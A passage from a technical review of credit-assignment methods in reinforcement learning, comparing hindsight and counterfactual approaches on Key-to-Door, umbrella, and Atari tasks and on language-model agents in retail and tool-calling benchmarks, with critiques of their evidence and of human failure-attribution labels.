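Meulemans and colleagues then compared each method's updates with the true gradient, using the same episodes for every method. They measured bias (how far the average update is from the true gradient), variance, and a signal-to-noise ratio that counts both bias and variance as noise. COCOA had the best ratio because its bias and variance were both fairly low. The state-based method had high variance, as the theory predicts, and the return-based method was biased even with the exact hindsight distribution. COCOA still had the best ratio when its coefficients were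 substantially wrong.

This is stronger evidence than a learning curve because it shows directly that the updates were more accurate. However, the track is an easy test of localisation. The decisive action always comes at the first step, so a rule that credits that step with the treasure would be right every time.

Lengthening the track hurt the other methods but had little effect on COCOA. A longer track also has more apples, so both the delay and the noise increase. The noise probably explains most of the effect, because Meulemans and colleagues formulate the task without discounting.

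The reward's size is a poor description when different objects pay the same amount. In the standard setting of Zheng and colleagues, an apple pays either 10 points or nothing, and the door also pays 10. An episode has 5.25 paying apples on average. If the outcome is "a reward of 10 points", the coefficient uses expected counts instead of probabilities and becomes

$$\frac{5.25+0.9}{5.25+0.18}-1\approx0.13.$$

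This coefficient still gives the right advantage on average, but it now credits the pickup for every apple that gives a reward, and it is harder to learn. Observing a reward of 10 points raises the probability that the agent took the key from 20% to only about 23%, whereas observing an opened door raises it to 100%. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple, the version that uses the reward's size did noticeably worse, while the version with learned features continued to do well.

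### Task interleaving

A simplified version of task interleaving, Mesnard and colleagues' design with query and answer rooms, removes the shortcut of always crediting the first step. Its noise comes from the agent's mistakes in the other tasks and from the random order of the rooms.

Both versions of COCOA made more correct choices than the other methods. Meulemans and colleagues also plotted the size of the learned coefficients for each pair of query room and reward room. For the version that uses the reward's size, the coefficients were large within a task and small between tasks. The state-based method did not separate the tasks. The plot includes pairs that should get no credit as well as pairs that should, so readers can check where the credit goes, though only by eye because the plot doesn't give an error score.

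### A weakness that Key-to-Door hides

COCOA applies its coefficients only to later rewards. It credits each action in full with the reward that arrives at the same step, even if that reward is purely random. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that this matters less in the one-dimensional Key-to-Door because no random reward arrives at the step with the key.

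The problem appeared in a 50-step umbrella task. Every step except the last gives a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12, and the last gives 0.02 if the first choice was right and −0.02 if it was wrong. By the earlier formula, detecting this 0.04 difference through the noise would take about 2,400 episodes with each choice. Even with the exact hindsight distribution, COCOA learned the right choice slowly.

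Ramesh and colleagues extended the coefficients to the immediate reward in a method called R-HCA. In a one-step task with two actions and very noisy rewards, R-HCA reduced the variance of the update from 5.99 to 0.11. They proved that R-HCA never increases the variance in one-step tasks or in tasks whose only reward comes at the end, but they also constructed a task where COCOA has lower variance than R-HCA.

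With learned hindsight models, R-HCA learned the umbrella task fastest, followed by COCOA and then the standard actor-critic agents. The state-based method did no better than the actor-critic agents. This fits the explanation above, because the state in this task records the first choice throughout the episode, much like a "has key" flag.

Another task varies delay and noise separately. A fruit falls for 39 steps, and the agent has to move a paddle under it, but the paddle freezes after the first L steps. Lowering L lengthens the delay between the last useful action and the reward without changing the noise. The final reward is +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. The noise comes from the earlier steps, each of which adds or subtracts κ points at random.

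At κ = 1.5, the total noise has a variance of about 86. The actor-critic agent failed almost completely when the paddle froze after four steps, while R-HCA did well for every value of L. At κ = 0.5, the variance is about 9.5, and the actor-critic agent was the best for almost every L, including some long delays. Hindsight was therefore worthwhile when delay was combined with high noise, since the actor-critic agent could usually handle delay alone.

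### Subtracting luck in hindsight

Counterfactual Credit Assignment, the method of Mesnard and colleagues, subtracts a better estimate of the return the agent should have expected from the actual return, rather than calculating a coefficient for each reward. Its hindsight baseline uses later information about luck, whereas an ordinary value function uses only what the agent knew when it acted. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of a footballer who plays badly but wins because of a strong teammate. Once she knows how good the teammate was, she should no longer take the win as evidence that she played well.

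In the high-variance version of Key-to-Door, suppose an agent collects all ten apples, which together are equally likely to be worth 10 or 100 points, and opens the 1-point door in 18% of episodes. An ordinary baseline is then 55.18 points, while a baseline conditioned on the apples' value is either 10.18 or 100.18.

| Episode | Return | Minus the ordinary baseline | Minus the hindsight baseline |
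|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable apples, opens the door | 101 | 45.82 | 0.82 |
| Valuable apples, leaves the key | 100 | 44.82 | −0.18 |
| Cheap apples, opens the door | 11 | −44.18 | 0.82 |
| Cheap apples, leaves the key | 10 | −45.18 | −0.18 |

With the hindsight baseline, what remains depends only on the door.

The extra information must be independent of the action, given the state in which the agent chose it. If the baseline's input also included whether the door had opened, it would predict 101 points after a success and 100 after a failure. Every difference between score and prediction would be zero, and the agent would learn nothing about the key. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when the information is independent, the average update stays correct and the variance of the advantage estimate never increases.

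The baseline can also use information that depends on the action, provided the baseline is multiplied by π(a | s)/P(a | s, Φ), where Φ is that information. This correction fails if Φ rules out an action, as when an open door shows that the agent did not leave the key behind. Even when the correction works, it can add variance.

The method learns a summary of the rest of the episode, and its training discourages the summary from containing information about the action. The summary can safely include the number of apples collected only if the agent collects apples equally well with and without the key. Supplying the apples' value by hand would require a designer to know in advance which events the agent can't influence.

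Mesnard and colleagues report that their method outperformed standard ones in the environments they built, including Key-to-Door and task interleaving. This is evidence that the baseline removed irrelevant variation. The method does not produce a number that links the pickup to the door, so to check the credit itself, a researcher would have to compare the estimated advantage at the pickup with the exact one.

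### Predicting how the episode would have changed

A world model is a network that predicts what the environment will do next. An agent can use one to simulate a new episode in which it takes a different action, but the random events in that episode will also differ. In the high-variance task, the resulting differences in reward hide the single point earned at the door.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a counterfactual world model, which takes a real episode and predicts how it would have gone with a different action but the same chance events. For example, if the agent left the key behind and found valuable apples, the prediction for picking up the key should keep those apples and change only what happens at the door. In most of the paper's tests, the agent combines one real episode with three predicted alternatives and compares the return of each with the average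 of the other three.

The method is guaranteed to lower variance only if luck outweighs the interaction between luck and actions, which is how much an action's effect depends on luck. With groups of four, the guarantee of lower variance than independent imagined episodes requires the standard deviation due to luck to be at least 3.8 times that due to the interaction. An agent that always collects ten apples easily meets this condition. But if it collects five or ten with equal probability, the value of each extra apple depends on luck, and the ratio is only about 3. The method may still help at that stage, but the guarantee no longer applies.

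Kim and colleagues adapted the one-step number-matching task of Mesnard and colleagues, which has noisy rewards. Over six trials, ordinary policy gradients and independent replays got much worse as the noise increased. Counterfactual Credit Assignment did better but varied a lot between trials. Kim and colleagues' method learned faster and more steadily. As the noise grew, the learned model became easier to train than an ordinary world model.

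Counterfactuals are particularly easy to compute in this task because the agent observes its choice plus the noise. If it chose 3 and observed 5.2, the noise was 2.2, so it would have observed 9.2 had it chosen 7. The counterfactual model has to learn only this arithmetic, while an ordinary world model has to learn the distribution of the noise.

True counterfactual replays are expensive. In a version with K agents that share one reward, each update requires one real interaction plus three replays per agent, or 1 + 3K in total. With ten agents, that is 31 interactions instead of one. When Kim and colleagues counted all of these, Counterfactual Credit Assignment did better than their method with true replays. Their method came out ahead once a learned model replaced the replays. (This count covers the updates. The model in this test also had to learn from pairs of outcomes with the same luck,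 which a simulator can produce but ordinary experience can't.)

They did without such pairs in Chrome's dinosaur game, where the agent jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles. They trained an ordinary world model on recorded play, worked out the random input that would have made it reproduce what happened, and ran it again with the same input but a different action.

| Method | Collisions per obstacle |
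|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 7.6% |
| Independent replays in the real game | 7.3% |
| Independent episodes from the world model | 7.9% |
| Counterfactual replays in the real game | 3.3% |
| Counterfactual episodes from the world model | 3.8% |

The learned model came close to true replays over fifteen training runs. These three experiments are good evidence that the method can separate actions from luck, but none of them includes a long distractor interval. The number-matching tasks last one step, and in the game the reward arrives as soon as the agent passes or hits an obstacle.

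### What the small tasks supply by construction

| What the methods need | How a small task supplies it |
|---|---|
| A description of the outcome that predicts the reward but reveals little else | The one-dimensional track has only a few reward values, and the treasure normally has its own |
| Successful episodes to learn from | Picking up the key is a single choice at the first step |
| Later information that the action did not affect | The simulator draws the apples' value without regard to the key |
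| An observation that reveals the luck | In the number-matching task, subtracting the choice gives the exact noise |

Rewards that vary continuously would violate the first condition. If every state had a slightly different reward, the reward would identify the state, and the false contributions would return. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating such rewards as noisy, so that several states could have produced the same one. This lowers the variance but introduces some bias.

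A hindsight model can become inaccurate when the policy changes, because the probabilities it should predict depend on the policy. Suppose a model learned that 20% of apples follow a pickup, but the agent now takes the key half the time. The model's coefficient for taking the key is then 0.2/0.5 − 1 = −0.6 for every apple, when it should be zero because taking the key doesn't affect the apples. With 52.5 points of apples, this error subtracts 31.5 points from the estimated advantage of taking the key, which should be 4.5, so the agent would learn to leave the key behind.

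For this reason, Meulemans and colleagues give the hindsight model the current policy's output as an extra input. Ramesh and colleagues describe a related model that predicts only a correction to the current policy. If it has learned nothing about apples, the correction and the coefficient are both zero. The model still has to train mostly on recent episodes, so it has few examples if the door rarely opens.

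Ramesh and colleagues also tried two standard control tasks where useful feedback comes quickly. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, R-HCA and COCOA did nearly as well as the actor-critic agent. In Lunar Lander, where the reward combines speed, tilt and leg contact, all the hindsight methods did much worse than the actor-critic agent. The researchers suspect that such a composite reward makes it hard for the model to identify which action was responsible. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not measure the model's accuracy there.

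## What these controlled tests leave out of realistic tasks

The hindsight methods that did well on the umbrella task did badly on Lunar Lander, where no single action decides the outcome. The same is true of most useful tasks. Key-to-Door also differs from these tasks in other ways, and each difference makes the task easier to learn or the credit assignment easier to check.

### What the design takes for granted

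Key-to-Door puts one decisive action in the first room. Suppose instead that success takes six steps in order, that the agent gets each one right with probability 0.9, and that a single mistake rules out the 1-point reward. The expected reward is 0.53 at the start and rises to 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1 as the agent completes the steps. Exact credit is therefore spread almost evenly, with no step getting more than about a fifth, and a method that credited only one step would be wrong whichever step it chose. Failed episodes are easier to interpret because the expected reward drops to zero at the mistake, a loss of between 0.53 and 0.90.

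The key also has no substitute. If either of two keys opened the door and the agent took both, removing one pickup wouldn't change the reward, so a replay that changes one action at a time would give both pickups zero credit. Only a replay without either key would show that together they are worth 10 points. Similarly, if an agent makes two fatal errors, correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure, so a search for a single error that caused it finds none.

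In the standard task, the key doesn't affect what happens in the apple room. Suppose instead that the key were heavy, so that an agent carrying it collected two fewer apples worth 5 points each. The earlier example agent, which opens the door 90% of the time when it has the key, would gain 9 points on average at the door by taking the key but lose 10 in the apple room, so it should leave the key. Ignoring apples when crediting actions in the key room is correct in the standard task, but here it would teach the agent to take the key.

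Touching a key is a visible event at one timestep, whereas a language model's decision to pursue a bad plan may take shape over a dozen paragraphs of reasoning. If 7.2 points of credit are spread evenly over 12 steps, each step gets 0.6, and its squared effect is 1/144 that of a single pickup worth all 7.2 points. No step stands out in that case, so a hit rate for the top step means very little.

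The scores described earlier also rely on the boundaries between rooms, for example to compare the pickup with other steps in the key phase. A coding session of 64 turns has no such boundaries, so a researcher has to decide which turns make a fair comparison.

Finally, the door reward is always correct. Suppose the example agent actually succeeds in 18% of episodes, but a faulty checker also passes 5% of its failures. Nearly a fifth of the reported successes are then false. If one particular action triggers the false passes, an accurate credit-assignment method will credit and reinforce that action. The method would still get an excellent localisation score, because the action did cause the reward.

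### When success needs a chain of calls

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, studied tasks that require a chain of actions instead of a single decisive one. Their agents are language models that handle retail customers' requests in the τ²-bench benchmark. To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement product and then write the exchange to a database. Successful runs need a chain of 5 to 8 such calls.

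A program measures progress by counting how many database fields hold their correct final values. Lookups don't change the database, so they earn no progress. In 98% of runs, all the progress came in a single turn, when the agent wrote its changes. The earlier calls were still necessary. In a sample of 16 successful runs, 72 of the 76 identifiers the agent used in its final writes did not appear in the customer's instructions, so it had to get them elsewhere.

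The main experiment used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. For each seed (a repetition with different random choices), the researchers collected one batch of 48 runs and trained several copies of the model on it. A run's advantage depended on how well it did compared with other attempts at the same task. The copies trained on the progress reward differed only in how training distributed this advantage over the turns. The score is the average share of required changes to database fields that the agent made correctly on new tasks.

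| Training signal | Mean score | Difference from uniform credit |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.522 | −0.041 |
| Pass or fail only | 0.484 | −0.079 |
| Progress, with uniform credit on every turn | 0.563 | – |
| Progress, with credit on the progress turn | 0.510 | −0.053 |
| Progress, with credit on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 | −0.052 |

Crediting the turn where the progress occurred did about as badly as crediting turns at random. Zhou and colleagues conclude that how many turns receive credit matters more than which ones do, because any single turn covers only a small part of the chain.

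This first experiment is weaker evidence than the averages suggest. Over the five seeds, credit on the progress turn trailed uniform credit by 0.003 to 0.134, and a 95% interval from those differences runs from about −0.12 to +0.01. Random credit beat uniform credit in one of its four seeds. The interval for the difference between crediting progress turns and crediting random turns is −0.07 to +0.10, so which turns get credit could matter as much as how many do, and the experiment would miss it.

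The scores also changed by as much as 0.16 when the researchers retested the same trained models. They therefore compared models within the same round of testing, which removes only the noise that affects both models equally.

The uniform version also assigned more credit in total, since every turn received the full advantage instead of a share of it. The researchers limited the size of each update, which largely equalises the effect, but they also ran a cleaner test with ToolACE-2-8B, a model specialised in calling tools, on a second benchmark, BFCL V3. The benchmark's checker inspects the state after every turn and exposes about two steps of a chain of five or six. With 20 seeds and the same total credit in every version, the differences from the version that spread credit over all turns were as follows.

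| Turns that received credit | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|
| The one turn with the most visible progress | −0.048 |
| About three turns with visible progress | −0.017 |
| About three random turns | −0.003 |
| All five or six tool calls | +0.010 |

Success improved as the credit covered more of the chain, which is good evidence for the proposed explanation. A related comparison on the same benchmark, with 32 seeds but unequal credit totals, also favoured uniform credit by 0.048 (interval 0.033 to 0.063). The small number of seeds therefore weakens the main experiment more than the general finding.

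Crediting three random turns nearly matches full coverage, probably because the random turns differ from run to run. Over a whole batch they reach every part of the chain, so random credit amounts to a noisier form of uniform credit. Credit for visible progress always falls on the same kind of turn, so the lookups never get any, however large the batch is. If this explanation is right, the random version doesn't isolate the effect of location as cleanly as it appears to.

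The last row also shows that crediting only some turns is not harmful in itself, since crediting only the tool calls did not measurably worsen the results.

Zhou and colleagues built a small synthetic task with known necessary turns to find out when targeted credit would outperform uniform credit. They varied how much of the chain the checker exposed, from none to all of it. As exposure increased, the advantage of targeted over uniform credit rose from −0.43 through −0.36, −0.27 and −0.11 to +0.36, crossing zero at about 81% exposure. If the five levels were evenly spaced, a straight line between the last two gives 81%, so the exact figure depends on a single large jump. For chains of 4 to 10 steps, the crossover stayed between 75% and 91%.

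By the same measure, τ²-bench exposes 12–20% of the chain and BFCL V3 about 40%. The crossover did not appear in a real model, Qwen3-8B, where concentrated credit did no better than uniform credit even after the researchers gave the model the missing information about correct lookups. The 80% figure therefore holds for the synthetic task but is not yet a rule for training agents.

Zhou and colleagues stopped all the comparisons with real models after the first policy update, because each copy would then start collecting different data. But the best distribution of credit probably changes during training. Once an agent almost always gets the lookups right, their advantage shrinks towards zero, and most of what it still has to learn may be in the write. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters completed the chain in only 24% of runs, compared with about 70% for the 14-billion model, and the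 way the researchers distributed credit made no clear difference to the smaller model.

These results are consistent with those from Key-to-Door. Uniform credit is a poor choice there because the steps in the apple room don't help the agent open the door and only add noise. It is sensible in the retail task, where much of the work before the write is necessary and brings no unrelated rewards. In a companion experiment with five seeds, the ordinary return, which credits each turn with all the progress from that turn onwards, did as well as full coverage. It works here because the lookups come before the write and there are no unrelated rewards to add noise.

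### A gain from weighting state-changing calls

Selvakumar's bookmarking preprint reports a result that seems to point the other way. Besides the watch-repair task, it includes an experiment in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that a language model operates by writing code. The method can't test which parts of the state the agent controls there, because the agent sees only text. Instead, it marks every turn containing a call that changes an app's state.

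The method then compares the text returned by each marked turn with the text at the end of the run. The six most similar turns receive weights that add up to 1, and everything else receives a weight of 0.05. After rescaling, these weights multiply the run's ordinary advantage. The formula can also blend in some unweighted whole-run credit, but that share was zero in the reported experiment, so the other turns received credit only through the 0.05 weight.

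After 200 rounds of training, the success rate was 0.458 with bookmarking and 0.354 without it. Each round had 48 runs, so these rates represent 22 and 17 successes. The difference would be about one standard error if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because several attempted the same task. Bookmarking had a higher success rate on medium tasks (0.50 against 0.19) but a lower one on easy tasks (0.50 against 0.58), and neither version solved any hard tasks. The results also come from training tasks, so they don't measure performance on new ones.

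Part of the gain with bookmarking may come from an easier mix of tasks. If the overall rates are averages over all runs, the figures for the three difficulty levels imply that hard tasks made up about 17% of the final round without bookmarking and 8% with it. If the mix had been the same in both, bookmarking would have scored about 0.417, and the gain would have been about 0.063 (three runs out of 48) instead of 0.104.

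Each version had only one seed, so chance could explain the whole difference. Selvakumar describes the result as a demonstration done with limited computing power, not confirmation of the method.

If the gain is real, it need not conflict with the retail results, because bookmarking concentrates credit much less. Suppose a run has 40 turns of equal length and the six selected turns are equally similar to the ending. Those six turns receive about 37% of the credit, and the other 34 share the remaining 63%. In the retail experiment, one turn usually received all the credit. The floor therefore keeps some credit spread along the chain, including on the lookups.

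In many runs, the method may not have changed the credit at all. When a run has six or fewer state-changing turns, the method gives them the same 0.05 weight as every other turn, so after rescaling the credit is uniform, as in the baseline. The two studies also differ in training length, with 200 rounds in one and a single update in the other. A more informative comparison would train both kinds of weighting on the same task and include a version that gives the same weights to randomly chosen turns.

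### From small tasks to Atari games

Some methods that passed the controlled tests have also done well on games not designed for them. Raposo and colleagues tried Synthetic Returns on Atari Skiing, where the player steers downhill through gates and is penalized for missed gates only at the end of the run. With the best seeds, the method solved the game about 25 times faster than the strongest published agent at the time, but performance varied greatly between seeds.

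The best seeds show that the method can solve a delayed task outside controlled tests, but not how often it will. If each seed had a one-in-four chance of success, a researcher who ran four seeds would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none succeed.

Researchers could also use Skiing to check where a method assigns credit. The final penalty depends on how many gates the player missed, and the emulator can record when each miss happened, so researchers could compare the learned reward with those moments, as in Delayed Catch. They can't tell from a fast learning curve alone whether the method credited the gates or something that usually accompanies good skiing.

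Most Atari games offer no such reference. With the pairwise weights of Zheng and colleagues, an agent did better than the standard agent in about twice as many games as it did worse. If better and worse results were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the overall gain is probably real. Its cause is less clear. The weights are meant to connect rewards with the actions responsible for them, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify in such complex games. The weights might also help by changing how quickly credit fades with delay, which would not require identifying the actions that caused the rewards.

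### What can stand in for a known decisive action

The most direct substitute for a designer's knowledge is to replay a run with a different action, which a simulator can do in Key-to-Door. For language-model agents, Zhang distinguishes three operations that are easily confused: feeding the earlier text back into the model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the outside environment. If a researcher feeds back the text of a shopping session but the shop's database still contains the order from the first attempt, the second attempt starts from a different situation.

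Even feeding the same text back can give slightly different behaviour. Zhang therefore recommends running several supposedly identical branches and measuring how much their results differ. A difference between two actions is meaningful only if it exceeds this variation.

Measuring an action's effect by continuing the task many times from before and after it can take too long to be practical. Suppose an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. For that difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, a researcher needs about 190 continuations from before the action and 190 from after it. Doing this at every turn of a 64-turn run takes about 12,000 continuations. Zhang notes that resetting an environment can take from seconds to minutes. At 30 seconds each, the resets alone would take 100 hours if done one after another. Some actions, such as posting to a real website, can't be undone.

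Written reasoning is easier to replay because there is no outside environment. Ielanskyi and colleagues split each chain of reasoning into segments and repeatedly sampled new endings from the points in between. They used the share of endings with a correct answer to estimate how promising the reasoning was at each point. This took 100 GPU-hours for 30 competition problems with up to 40 segments each. Cutting the endings short would save time, but many would have reached the correct answer later, so slow but sound reasoning would look worse than it is.

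In one example, about five samples brought the standard deviation of an estimate below 0.1, but other cases need more. If each ending either passes or fails and half of them pass, it takes 25 samples to reach 0.1. The credit for a segment is the difference between two such estimates, so it is even noisier.

RREDCoT avoids the sampling. After each segment, it measures the probability the model assigns to a reference answer and to a reference solution, and credits the segment with the increase. For example, if a segment raised the probability of the reference answer from 0.2 to 0.5, that would add 0.3 to the segment's credit. Among the methods compared, RREDCoT's credit agreed best with the sampled estimates, especially towards the end of the reasoning.

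Crediting a segment by its effect on the probability of a reference solution can be misleading when a problem has several correct solutions. A segment that starts a different valid proof may make the reference solution less probable and so receive negative credit. The same problem would arise in Key-to-Door if a second key also opened the door. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive this bias and argue that it should usually be small for mathematics problems, because they consider the solutions essentially unique. Uniqueness seems more plausible for final answers than for the derivations that lead to them.

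Models trained with RREDCoT scored higher than those trained with uniform credit on four of five mathematics tests, although training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. As with the Atari results, the scores suggest that the credit was useful. Its agreement with sampled endings is more direct evidence that the credit was accurate, but the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the sampling.

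A researcher can also plant an error by replacing one correct action in a run with a wrong one and letting the agent continue. The researcher then knows where the error is, but not whether it caused a later failure. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs normally and in 20% after the error. Of every 100 runs with the error, 80 fail, and about 40 of those would have failed anyway, so labelling the planted error as the cause of every failure would be wrong about half the time. The researcher can estimate the share that would have failed anyway by rerunning the agent from the same starting points without the error.

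Planted errors may also look unnatural, so a method could detect them from wording or a tool call that doesn't fit the rest of the run, without learning anything about consequences. A harmless edit that looks equally out of place would serve as a control, like the decoy key.

The remaining option is to ask people to label real failures. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three experts spent 84 hours in total labeling 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. Before discussion, each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels. When the study tested language models against these labels, the best method matched the labeled step in only 14.2% of runs. Some of the misses are the models' errors, but even a method that always found the true step would score below 100% against labels that are sometimes wrong.

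The definition behind the labels is also a problem. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. But the formal definition also corrects the later actions. Read literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, even if the agent fully recovered from it, because the run would succeed if everything from that point on were corrected. The annotators instead looked for the most serious mistake, which is more sensible but harder to apply consistently.

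*DCFA* (2026), a later paper that uses the same 184 runs, illustrates the ambiguity. It also defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. In its example, one agent returns incomplete search results, another then invents the missing information, and the paper calls the invention decisive. But if complete search results would have led to the right answer, the incomplete search is the decisive error under the paper's own definition. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* uses the labels but describes them differently, as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. An action can contribute to a failure even if correcting it would not have been enough for success.

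The same paper compares its method with AgenTracer, a model trained on a larger set of about 2,500 failed runs, each labeled with the step blamed for the failure. More examples reduce random error but don't settle which definition is right. The labels also cover only failures, so they don't identify which steps in a successful run deserve credit.

### Why a contrived task is still useful

Hung and colleagues defend their contrived task because it gives them control. The difficulties with substitutes make this defence stronger than it may first appear. Researchers using the task can change the variance of the apple rewards and nothing else, or run a control task like Passive Visual Match. They have no obvious equivalent when studying a collection of failed customer-service runs.

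A failure in a simple task is particularly informative. When an agent often finds the key but still doesn't learn to fetch it, the cause can't be a faulty checker or an ambiguous label. But the failure comes from a specific difficulty that a realistic task may not have. Learning from plain returns, for example, works well without noisy apple rewards but poorly with them. A method that fails the harder versions of Key-to-Door may therefore still be useful for other tasks.

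Small tasks also take little enough computing that researchers can repeat them. Selvakumar was able to run 20 seeds per method for watch repair but only one for AppWorld. Of the 42 papers on language models that Zhang audited, only 10 repeated the training to measure uncertainty, and 21 reported no uncertainty at all. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget across the methods they compared. A researcher may learn less about a method from one training run on a realistic task than from 20 on an artificial one.

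Researchers can also design tasks that are more realistic than finding a key in a grid but more controlled than a software project. Zhang calls for agent tasks with planned branching points where the experimenter can save and restore the state. In a retail task, for example, a search could return two customers with the same name, only one of whom placed the order. The researcher could save the session there, continue it many times with each customer, and measure how much the choice matters for a particular agent. The rest of the task could keep its long chain of lookups and writes.

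Zhang does not expect such tasks to provide an assumption-free label for credit. The measured effect would still depend on the alternative action, how the agent continues and the final reward. The same is true of Key-to-Door, where the advantage of taking the key shrinks as the agent improves.

Researchers can also relax the assumptions of Key-to-Door one at a time. Sun and colleagues already require several keys for one reward. Other versions could let either of two keys open the door, make the key heavy enough to affect apple-picking, or have the door occasionally give the reward when it shouldn't. If a method handles one key but fails with two interchangeable ones, the researcher knows which change caused the failure.
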